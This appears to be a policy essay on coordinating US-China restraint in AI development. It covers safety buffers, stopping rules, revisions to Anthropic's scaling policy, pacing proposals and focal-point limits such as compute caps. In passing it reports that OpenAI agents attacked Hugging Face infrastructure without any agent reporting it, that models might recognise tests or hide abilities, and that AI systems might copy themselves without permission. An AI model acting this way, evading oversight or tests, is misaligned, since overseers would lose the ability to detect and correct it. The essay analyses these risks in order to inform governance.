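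Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. News agencies disagree about what he said next. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The second version would leave more room for a limit agreed between the US and China alone.

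Xi also sent more than one message. According to Prokerala, he told the same gathering that the digital economy and AI were engines of growth and urged governments to use AI to upgrade their industries. Xinhua reported that in his meeting with Trump, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", his name for AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne.

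Both countries were still trying to get ahead. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

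### Telling words from beliefs

These statements are poor evidence of where either leader places the danger threshold. Trump was addressing American companies and voters as well as Xi. Xi's phrase "human control" can cover several concerns. Lonergan observes that China regards the security risks of AI partly as risks to the regime and the Communist Party. Beijing might therefore consider a system out of control because it threatened the party's authority, even if its operators could shut it down at any time.

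Actions are better evidence, but they can have several explanations. B stops at 55 because it thinks the threshold could be as high as 95 and would lose 40 by crossing it. A state that thought the threshold could be no higher than 75, but would lose only 20, would also stop at 55. Evidence of a lower threshold could make either state stop earlier, but the second could also be underestimating how much it would lose by crossing the threshold. A rival that saw only where a state stopped would not know which belief to challenge. Restrictions on chip exports are similarly ambiguous, because an American government might want them whether it feared a careless China or simply wanted to win.

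The most informative action would be a domestic sacrifice that made sense only if a government thought the danger was close. The government might delay a leading model from one of its own companies, disconnect AI from critical infrastructure or let foreign experts test its systems. Nothing the two leaders announced at their 2026 meetings required such a sacrifice.

The record is consistent with both governments placing the threshold well above current systems, or with leaders who have never formed an estimate and leave the judgement to their companies or most trusted advisers. In either case, someone advising a third country should not treat talk of human control as a sign that the US or China will stop soon. The incident channel shows that both governments see some common danger in AI. But Kreps told ABC News that although both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, the value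 they place on AI for global competition makes ambitious joint action very difficult.

### Whether shared evidence would help

In the example, A does not need to persuade B to accept its estimate in full. If B came to believe that the threshold could be no higher than 75, it would stop at 35, even though A puts the upper limit at 65. If the two met halfway and both used a range of 35 to 80, they would stop at 40, with an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe by that estimate. As in the earlier race, the important evidence is whatever lowers the top of B's range.

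Joint evaluations could provide such evidence. Testers from both countries would agree in advance on how to interpret the results, then run the same tests on the same systems. One test of a system at 35 would reveal little about the danger at 55, but tests on a series of systems might reveal a trend. Suppose safeguards failed in 1 per cent of trials at a capability of 25, in 2 per cent at 30 and in 4 per cent at 35. If the rate kept doubling every 5 units, it would reach 64 per cent at 55. B would have good reason to reconsider its plan before anyone had built a system at that level.

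This works only if control weakens gradually. If control fails at a sharp threshold, or if the models recognise the tests, A may see reassuring results and become as confident as B.

Access is another obstacle. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so entangled that monitoring them would expose military and economic secrets. Testing older models would reduce this problem. A test of trends needs older models anyway, but it would also need some results from recent ones.

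One advantage of sharing incident data is that the two governments have already agreed on a channel for it. A government's report of its own accident is also more believable than a warning, because it exposes a weakness. But a government can report only what it knows, and OpenAI took about ten weeks to connect its agents' first messages with the attack on Hugging Face.

The country receiving a report might also blame the accident on its rival's poor engineering. To rule this out, the report would need to describe the safeguards in place and the access the agents had. Chinese engineers could check their own systems for the same fault if they had details like those from OpenAI's later test, in which ChatGPT's usual protections greatly reduced a model's tendency to attack infrastructure.

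Lonergan compares the planned dialogue and channel with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. Those were voluntary steps that made the United States and the Soviet Union less secretive towards each other, and they were meant to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Reducing that risk is a more modest aim than changing what a government believes about the threshold. A channel could be valuable for keeping both sides calm during an accident, but B might still plan to go to 55.

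Exchanges between scientists could reveal the reasons behind an estimate. In a few days of discussion, researchers might find that they disagree about whether language models could become superintelligent, or how well a particular safeguard works, and then design a test to settle the question. They would still have to get their conclusions to leaders who might not want to hear them.

Such contacts are also becoming politically risky. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. After that, a researcher at an American laboratory may hesitate to discuss its safeguards with a Chinese colleague. Exchanges would be easier to defend if both governments approved the participants and topics beforehand and the scientists began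 with incidents that were already public, such as July's break-in.

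## Setting a safety buffer and a stopping rule

A government can decide how early its own developers must stop, even though it cannot make a rival agree with its estimate of the danger. Halting only when measured capability reaches the lowest plausible danger threshold would probably be too late, because tests are infrequent, a halt takes time, and a model may be able to do more than its tests have shown. The government therefore needs a safety buffer, a deliberate gap between measured capability and that threshold. It also needs a stopping rule, fixed in advance, that specifies which observation halts development and for how long.

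### Working out the buffer

Suppose a government puts the lowest plausible threshold at 35 on the scale from 0 to 100. (All the figures here are invented.) Its developers' systems gain 3 units a month and the government tests them every two months, so a system that narrowly passes one test can gain 6 units before the next. It takes another month for officials to confirm the result and developers to shut down their training runs, which adds 3 units. People also get more out of a finished model by giving it better tools, so the government allows 5 units for ability that testers have not yet discovered. The buffer is therefore 14 units, and development has to stop at a measured capability of 21.

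In the worst case, a system scores just under 21 and development continues. Two months later it scores almost 27, and it reaches almost 30 before everything stops. With 5 units of undiscovered ability, its true capability is just under 35.

A government that meant to take no risk and used 35 as its stopping point could still end up at 49. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 35 to 65, reaching 49 would carry a 47 per cent chance of crossing it.

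The buffer has to grow when development speeds up:

| | Growth of 3 a month | Growth of 6 a month | Growth of 6 a month, with tests and halts twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest plausible threshold | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Growth between tests | −6 | −12 | −6 |
| Growth during a halt | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Undiscovered ability | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Measured capability at which to stop | 21 | 12 | 21 |

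A government at 15 that thought it had two months left would already have needed to stop. If it kept the old limit of 21, its systems could reach 44. The growth figure therefore has to be a forecast for the coming months, because an average of past months will be too low if AI is taking over more of the research. METR already estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

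Testing more often may not shrink the buffer if the tests are hurried, because hurried tests miss more. In the original example, monthly tests would take 3 units off the buffer. But if they also raised the allowance for undiscovered ability from 5 units to 8, the stopping point would still be 21.

Undiscovered ability is the hardest item to estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. An allowance based on steady growth does not protect against a sudden change. A government can reduce that risk by limiting how much more computing power each model uses than the last and testing each model before developers start on the next.

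The rule also has to specify when development may resume. A date alone is a poor condition, because the threshold may not have moved since the halt began. Better safeguards are a good reason to resume. If they raised the lowest plausible threshold from 35 to 41, the stopping point would move from 21 to 27. Better tests would also help by reducing the allowance for undiscovered ability. A minimum waiting time is still useful because delayed harm may appear during it.

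### What the current rules require

The European Union's rules come closest to this arithmetic. They appear in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can sign. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer must assess each systemic risk before releasing a model and quantify a safety margin that allows for gaps in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. The Future of Life Institute notes in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) that signatories must base decisions about developing and using a model, as well as releasing it, on whether its risks are acceptable.

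Each company chooses its own level of acceptable risk, which could make the margin meaningless. The main protection is a requirement, noted by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, that companies define their criteria beforehand, so they cannot relax them just before a release. Companies must also make particular people responsible for the decision. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

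Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to evaluate models, order corrections, fine companies and have models withdrawn (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). These powers could make the EU's rules much stronger than a company's promise, but the office has barely begun to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the office sent companies its first formal requests for information, which do not stop a model, though Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes them as more demanding than their title suggested. The office may also learn of problems late. A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of July's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

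Company policies usually treat a capability threshold as a reason to add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All twelve companies name capabilities that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

A developer's promise to stop can depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace its researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while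 it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' systems, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

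Anthropic suggests that adding earlier, more easily measured thresholds for automated research may be sensible, with milder precautions triggered at those points. Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses models for seven kinds of risk, including strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks a level of risk that the laboratory considers intolerable, whether or not another state threatens to respond.

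The distance between the yellow and red lines can serve as a buffer if developers halt at the yellow line. With a red line at 35, the yellow line in the original example would have to be at 21. If developers only watched more closely after reaching the yellow line, they could cross the red line before anyone stopped them. A laboratory could also move the lines if it had set them itself.

In its July policy, Anthropic wrote that no developer had yet had to pause for safety while others carried on without strong safeguards. In November it announced several delays. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic CEO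 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

These delays show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. They are weaker evidence that a stopping rule works, because Amodei presented the training delay as a proactive choice. Anthropic decided that it needed better security and alignment than it had, and it will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asks whether the company had just finished a round of training and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Another points out that the company has also moved many researchers from capability work to safety, which would be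 a real sacrifice.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A government can also slow development without deciding exactly where it must end. Suppose its developers are at 12 and slow from 3 units a month to 2. Less growth then happens between tests and during a halt, so the buffer shrinks to 11 and the stopping point rises from 21 to 24. The developers would reach that point in six months instead of three, which gives safety researchers more time to improve the safeguards.

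The main purpose of the plan Amodei proposed in September 2026 is to gain that extra time. Under what he calls pacing, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators working inside each company would confirm that they had. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek similar coordination with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

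In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to put some of this into practice. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would also have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Meanwhile, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own.

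The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these waits would gain. Lifland's figures are medians from a simulation and are highly uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait is estimated to gain much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants, even under the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Older models and people can keep helping with research in the meantime.

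Anthropic's six-week training delay gains even less time, two or three days in Lifland's model, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be reasonable, because starting a large training run six weeks late could hurt a company's position in a close race but does little to slow AI as a whole if the company's other research continues.

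Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to enforce a slower pace. One option is to limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. The other is to block the training or release of a model until its safeguards are good enough. According to CyberScoop, Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to make their technology safer. Lifland's group prefers computing limits. Lifland accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but expects disputes over which models qualify because risk assessment is so immature. A computing limit avoids much of that argument, but officials would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved, or it would become less effective.

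### Whether slowing is enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog too thick to see the edge. He had read Amodei's September essay as proposing to slow to 50 km/h, though he thought the driver should stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he raised that figure to 85 km/h.

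Häggström supports this with a calculation. If it takes six more generations of models to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. This is generous to Anthropic because he assumes that no progress happens during the waits. By the same arithmetic, six waits of 90 days would add about 18 months.

Slower growth reduces the buffer needed, just as driving more slowly shortens a car's stopping distance, but this helps only a driver who is prepared to brake. If the edge could be anywhere ahead and nothing would reveal it in time, a slower driver still goes over it, only later. Amodei answers that the risk is not fixed, because developers can use the extra time to build better safeguards. In Häggström's analogy, this would move the canyon further away while the car drives towards it. Slowing down is therefore as useful as the safety research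 it makes possible, and it is not enough if that research takes many years.

Lifland argues that pausing AI research now would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and that the US should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

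Amodei rejects a pause because he believes people can build AI safely, does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and expects the technology to bring great benefits. But in June, two of his colleagues at Anthropic, including its head of policy, called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

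Amodei's figures suggest that he needs Chinese cooperation more than his argument implies. He wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Taking an extra year or two would use up that lead unless China slowed down too or fell further behind. He hopes to achieve the first through talks with China and the second through tighter controls on the chips it can buy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But if Lifland is right about the research, precautions that take no more than 6 to 12 months may not be enough.

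Häggström and Amodei also disagree about whether a company should stop if its rivals do not. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with an illustrative example in which things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. On those numbers, if Anthropic's rivals are certain to carry on, stopping alone doubles the risk of a bad outcome from 20 to 40 per cent.

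The answer changes if Anthropic's decision could influence its rivals. Suppose there is an even chance that they would stop too, and that nothing would go wrong if everyone stopped. The risk from stopping is then half of 40 per cent, or 20 per cent, the same as the risk from continuing. If rivals are any more likely to follow, Anthropic should stop. The commenter also assumes that Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals, but each company is likely to believe this about itself.

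### How a buffer fails

Competition shrinks a safety buffer because each unit of buffer reduces the lead by one unit. Officials who want to go further will probably cut the allowance for undiscovered ability first, since nobody can prove that the ability exists. If they cut it from 5 units to 2 and assumed that a halt would take two weeks instead of a month, the stopping point would rise from 21 to 25.5, even though the danger had not changed.

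In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a much larger commitment. According to PC Gamer, the company's earlier policy implied that it would temporarily pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguards and that it added regular reports on overall risk. Those reports inform outsiders about the danger but do not require anyone to stop.

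A buffer also fails if a rival continues past the stopping point. If one state stops at 21 and another goes on to a measured 35, the first falls 14 units behind and is still exposed to any catastrophe the second causes. Anthropic says it made its commitments conditional because, if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

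However, this condition can remove most of the restraint. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another developer has already released one. The promise to delay while in the lead has a similar weakness. If a rival is 6 units behind and gains 3 a month, it will catch up in two months, and Anthropic's commitment to wait will lapse even if Anthropic's safeguards haven't improved. Two developers with the same policy could take turns waiting for the other to catch up and still cross the threshold.

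Developers may also rewrite a rule when it begins to constrain them. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the dangerous level of capability, and new tests every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), one round of tests was three days late and some tests were not designed to establish the buffer. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months and replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates. It said that the three-month schedule had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but uncertainty about the right size of a buffer is normally a reason for a larger one. At 3 units a month, the three extra months between tests would also have required a buffer 9 units larger.

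The definition of automated research has changed too. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the relevant threshold, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. The complete rewrite of the policy followed two weeks later. In April the company specified that progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if AI kept progress at 3 units a month when it would otherwise have fallen to 1.5, AI would have doubled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold.

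Anthropic's reason for the change is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady pace does not show. The new wording could still have an effect, since the company told investors in November that it might soon meet the threshold. Anthropic also publishes its changes, so outsiders can follow them. But a developer's own employees still decide what its rules mean. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself when Amodei's own company is winning the race.

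Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments the legal power to block dangerous models from large developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train. A law is harder to rewrite than a company policy, but officials will still have to revise its limits as tests and safeguards improve. When they do, they should check whether the old wording would have required a halt. If so, the old rule should continue to apply to that model, and someone with nothing to gain from continued development should approve the new one. Even a well-founded revision, like Canada's lower limit for cod, is hard to trust when it permits what the government already wanted to do.

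## Choosing a visible line in place of the unknown threshold

Two governments can agree on where to stop even if they disagree about where the danger threshold lies. In the earlier example, State A put the threshold's upper limit at 65, State B put it at 95, and neither could prove the other wrong. They could still adopt an agreed line, a visible limit that replaces the unknown threshold, as long as each expected the other to respect it. Many limits are possible, so they need some way to choose one.

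### How rivals settle on a limit

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* how people can coordinate without communicating. Two people who must divide $100 this way, and who get nothing if their claims add up to more, will probably each claim $50. The split works because each person expects the other to choose it, whether or not it is fair. Economists use the term "focal point" for a solution that people converge on because it stands out.

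Focal points matter even when the parties can talk. Negotiators would usually accept a little less than they are demanding, and the other side knows it. In Schelling's example, someone who has been demanding 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold firm there. If they retreat to 49, the other side will expect them to keep retreating. The best defence of an arbitrary limit is that there is no other obvious place to stop.

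Schelling applied this idea to limits that enemies observed in war, often without negotiating them. In the Second World War, the powers fighting in Europe did not use poison gas against each other's forces. A rule allowing some gas, perhaps only in defence, might have suited one side better, but unlike a rule of no gas, it would have left open how much could be used and where. In the Korean War, the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River, the border with China, and it used no nuclear weapons.

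In passages from *Arms and Influence* reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling asks why a country allowed ten nuclear weapons would stop before the eleventh. A small nuclear bomb need not do more damage than TNT of equal explosive power, but the limit holds because everyone treats the bomb as different. The limit grew stronger as states observed it, and by 1964 President Johnson could point to nineteen years without nuclear attack. Schelling adds that if the US had wanted to use these weapons freely later, it would have had a reason to use them in Korea even without a military need. A government that wants no limits on AI has a similar reason to cross a proposed line early, before other states start to rely on it.

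The most visible line may favour one side. And if somebody breaks it, the parties may not find another in time to stop the conflict from spreading.

Climate negotiators also chose a line that stood out. In 2010 governments agreed to try to hold global warming below 2°C, and in 2015 they promised to keep it well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. Scientists know of no threshold at exactly 2°C. Harm increases well below that level, and estimates of how much warming would make particular ice sheets or forests collapse fall on both sides of it. A target of 1.9°C would have been just as defensible, but no government would have expected the others to agree on it.

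The 2°C target gave countries a common measure for their pledges, but it did not specify how much each should cut, and global emissions have risen since 2010. No country takes the world past 2°C by itself, so nobody can accuse a single country of crossing the line. An AI limit can avoid this weakness by applying to each state's own projects.

### Four tests for a line

A conspicuous line can still be useless. A good one should pass four tests:

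- It lies below any plausible danger threshold, with room for a safety buffer.
- Both sides would recognise a crossing. Given the same facts, they would agree on whether one had happened.
- Each side can verify the facts about the other.
- No obvious stopping place lies above it. Otherwise a government can cross the line and promise to stop at the next one.

None of the five limits in the table passes all four.

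| Proposed line | Below any plausible threshold? | Would both sides recognise a crossing? | Can they verify it? | No obvious stopping place above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Probably, for now | Yes | Yes, with inspectors | No |
| Ban on fully automated AI research | No | Not reliably | Poorly | Yes |
| Ban on self-replication | Uncertain | Mostly | Poorly | Yes |
| Ban on superintelligence | No | No | No | Yes |
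| Humans decide on military action | Does not limit capability | Only in clear cases | Poorly | Only for nuclear weapons |

### A cap on training compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) contains a draft treaty that borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. A more recent draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller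 runs would need neither.

Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues proposed a low cap. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train, four times the proposed limit, and people have used it since January 2025 without losing control of it. Most proposed limits have weaker evidence behind them. But the cap would apply only to new training, and stronger models already exist. Scher and colleagues warn that once developers have trained a system that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments will also have to control how people run it. That point is much closer now than when they wrote. If governments capped only training, developers could still use today's best models to search for better algorithms.

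The cap's main strength is that inspectors can verify it, because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second in practice, a hidden group of 16 would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. A hidden group of 1,600, costing about $50 million, would need only two weeks, so inspectors would have to find secret sites of that size almost as soon as they opened. The draft relies on supply records, power consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to locate them.

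A state can exceed the cap in small steps, because no clear difference separates 10<sup>24</sup> calculations from 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The next round number, 10<sup>25</sup>, is also an obvious place to stop, and the law that Anthropic proposes would start to apply there. The rule about where chips may be is harder to break gradually. "No large group of chips without inspectors" is simple, like "no gas", and a government that expels inspectors has plainly broken it. Two rivals might do best to agree on inspection as the line and have inspectors check the number of calculations, among other things.

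### Bans on automated research, self-replication and superintelligence

A ban on fully automated AI research would stop the process that Burnham and Amodei fear most. Full automation is also the highest possible limit, since AI cannot do more than all of the work. But the danger might begin earlier, while people still direct the research and judge its results, and the ban would allow that. A company could even comply by employing one person to approve everything. Lowering the limit to 90 per cent would be safer, but it would make the limit a matter of degree, and rivals would then argue about how to measure the share of work done by AI.

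It would also be hard to verify. Scher and colleagues propose detecting forbidden research partly by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. As AI takes over the work, fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing. Inspectors also can't count on the laboratory's AI agents to report violations, since none of OpenAI's did in July.

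A ban on self-replication would forbid AI systems from copying themselves onto computers without permission. The ban would have to depend on permission because developers run thousands of copies of a model every day, but the difference between one unauthorised copy and none is still clear. The rival government would struggle to find out about an unauthorised copy, since even OpenAI was slow to understand what its own agents were doing. People could also lose control of a system that never left its owner's data centre.

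A deeper problem with this ban is that an AI could copy itself without any government deciding that it should, whereas Schelling's limits restrained things that governments decided to do. A government can promise not to build systems for that purpose, and to halt development if one copies itself anyway. Self-replication therefore works better as the trigger for a stopping rule than as an agreed line.

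A ban on superintelligence is the easiest to explain to the public, and tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 call for one. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system could escape control long before it met that definition, and there is no agreed test for whether a system meets it. Their draft therefore aims to prevent superintelligence but sets its limit on computing power. The word has also become less useful. According to CBS News, the White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". If the term covers every AI system, a ban on superintelligence would either forbid them all or leave unclear which ones it forbids.

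### Human decisions in war

The United States and China have agreed on one limit. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi reached an understanding to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes Bessent saying in the same interview both that humans must always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

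The word "major" creates the kind of uncertainty that "no gas" avoided. A much clearer, narrower rule is that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes two proposals for extending it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants explicit red lines around nuclear weapons and their command systems, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed these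 ideas when the article appeared in September.

Even a precise rule would be hard to verify. After an attack, the victim could not easily tell whether a person had ordered it, approved it without reading the details, or learned of it afterwards.

The Shenzhen understanding could prevent an accidental war, but it does not limit how capable an AI system the two countries may build, how much computing power they may use or how much AI research they may automate. Bessent said it had nothing to do with their competition over AI. Both countries could obey it and still cross the danger threshold in a civilian laboratory.

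### Britain's proposed compact

Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

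These measures would help governments notice trouble, and independent checks could later support a limit. But the proposed compact does not limit capability, training or automated research. Burnham calls for "a line in the sand", which he defines by the principle that humans must always retain control. A government would learn that it had broken this principle only after losing control. An agreed line has to be set earlier, at something a government can see and still stop.

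Britain could add a visible line of its own. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Schelling observes that a mediator's suggestion often settles a dispute because it is the only specific one available. Even a proposal that nobody has accepted can become the focal point if each side knows that the other has heard it. Britain could never force the United States or China to stop, but it might influence where they stop by naming a definite limit before anyone else does.

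### If the line is too high

An arbitrary line may lie above the true threshold, and governments may assume that everything below it is safe. Two states that both believe the threshold lies between 35 and 65 could stop at 35 without an agreement and run no risk. If they agree on 40 because it is a round number, and each treats this as permission to advance, they will race to 40 and run a 17 per cent risk that neither would have chosen.

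The usual reply is that states might go much further without a line. With a range of 0 to 100, the two states in the earlier race ran a 60 per cent risk. An agreed line at 30 would halve it. This reply is strong when rivals are bold, but much weaker when they would have stopped early anyway. Before proposing a line, a government should estimate where each side would stop without one.

A government can reduce the false comfort by keeping its own rule to stop below the agreed line if test results worsen. It can also favour limits below what developers have already done safely, as MIRI's cap was when Scher and colleagues proposed it. Returning to a level that has proved safe should carry little new risk, provided that no delayed harm emerges and the same amount of computing power still produces a similar system.

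### Why a fixed line weakens

As algorithms improve, the same amount of computing power produces a more capable system. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies this rate to their limits.

| Years after the agreement | Calculations at the starting algorithms that would match a run at a fixed cap | Cap that would hold capability constant | H100 chips allowed outside monitored buildings |
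|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5 |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 |
| 4 | 81 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0 |

One answer is to set a schedule in advance for lowering the cap. Dividing it by ten every two years would slightly more than offset this rate of improvement, and both sides could easily remember and defend the rule. But a fixed schedule can't adjust to sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven. AI could also speed up the search for better algorithms. If it doubled the pace, what a fixed cap allows would grow ninefold each year instead of threefold. The limit on unmonitored chips would also eventually have to cover ordinary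 computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable to monitor.

They propose restricting research on better algorithms as well. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary here. Medium-sized training runs would still be allowed, but inspectors would check that they used only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar method as a sign of forbidden research. The cap would then lose its effect more slowly, but two rivals would depend on a ban that is much harder to verify than the location of chips. A falling cap is easier to agree on and could gain a few years by itself.

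### How growing compute shortens an agreement

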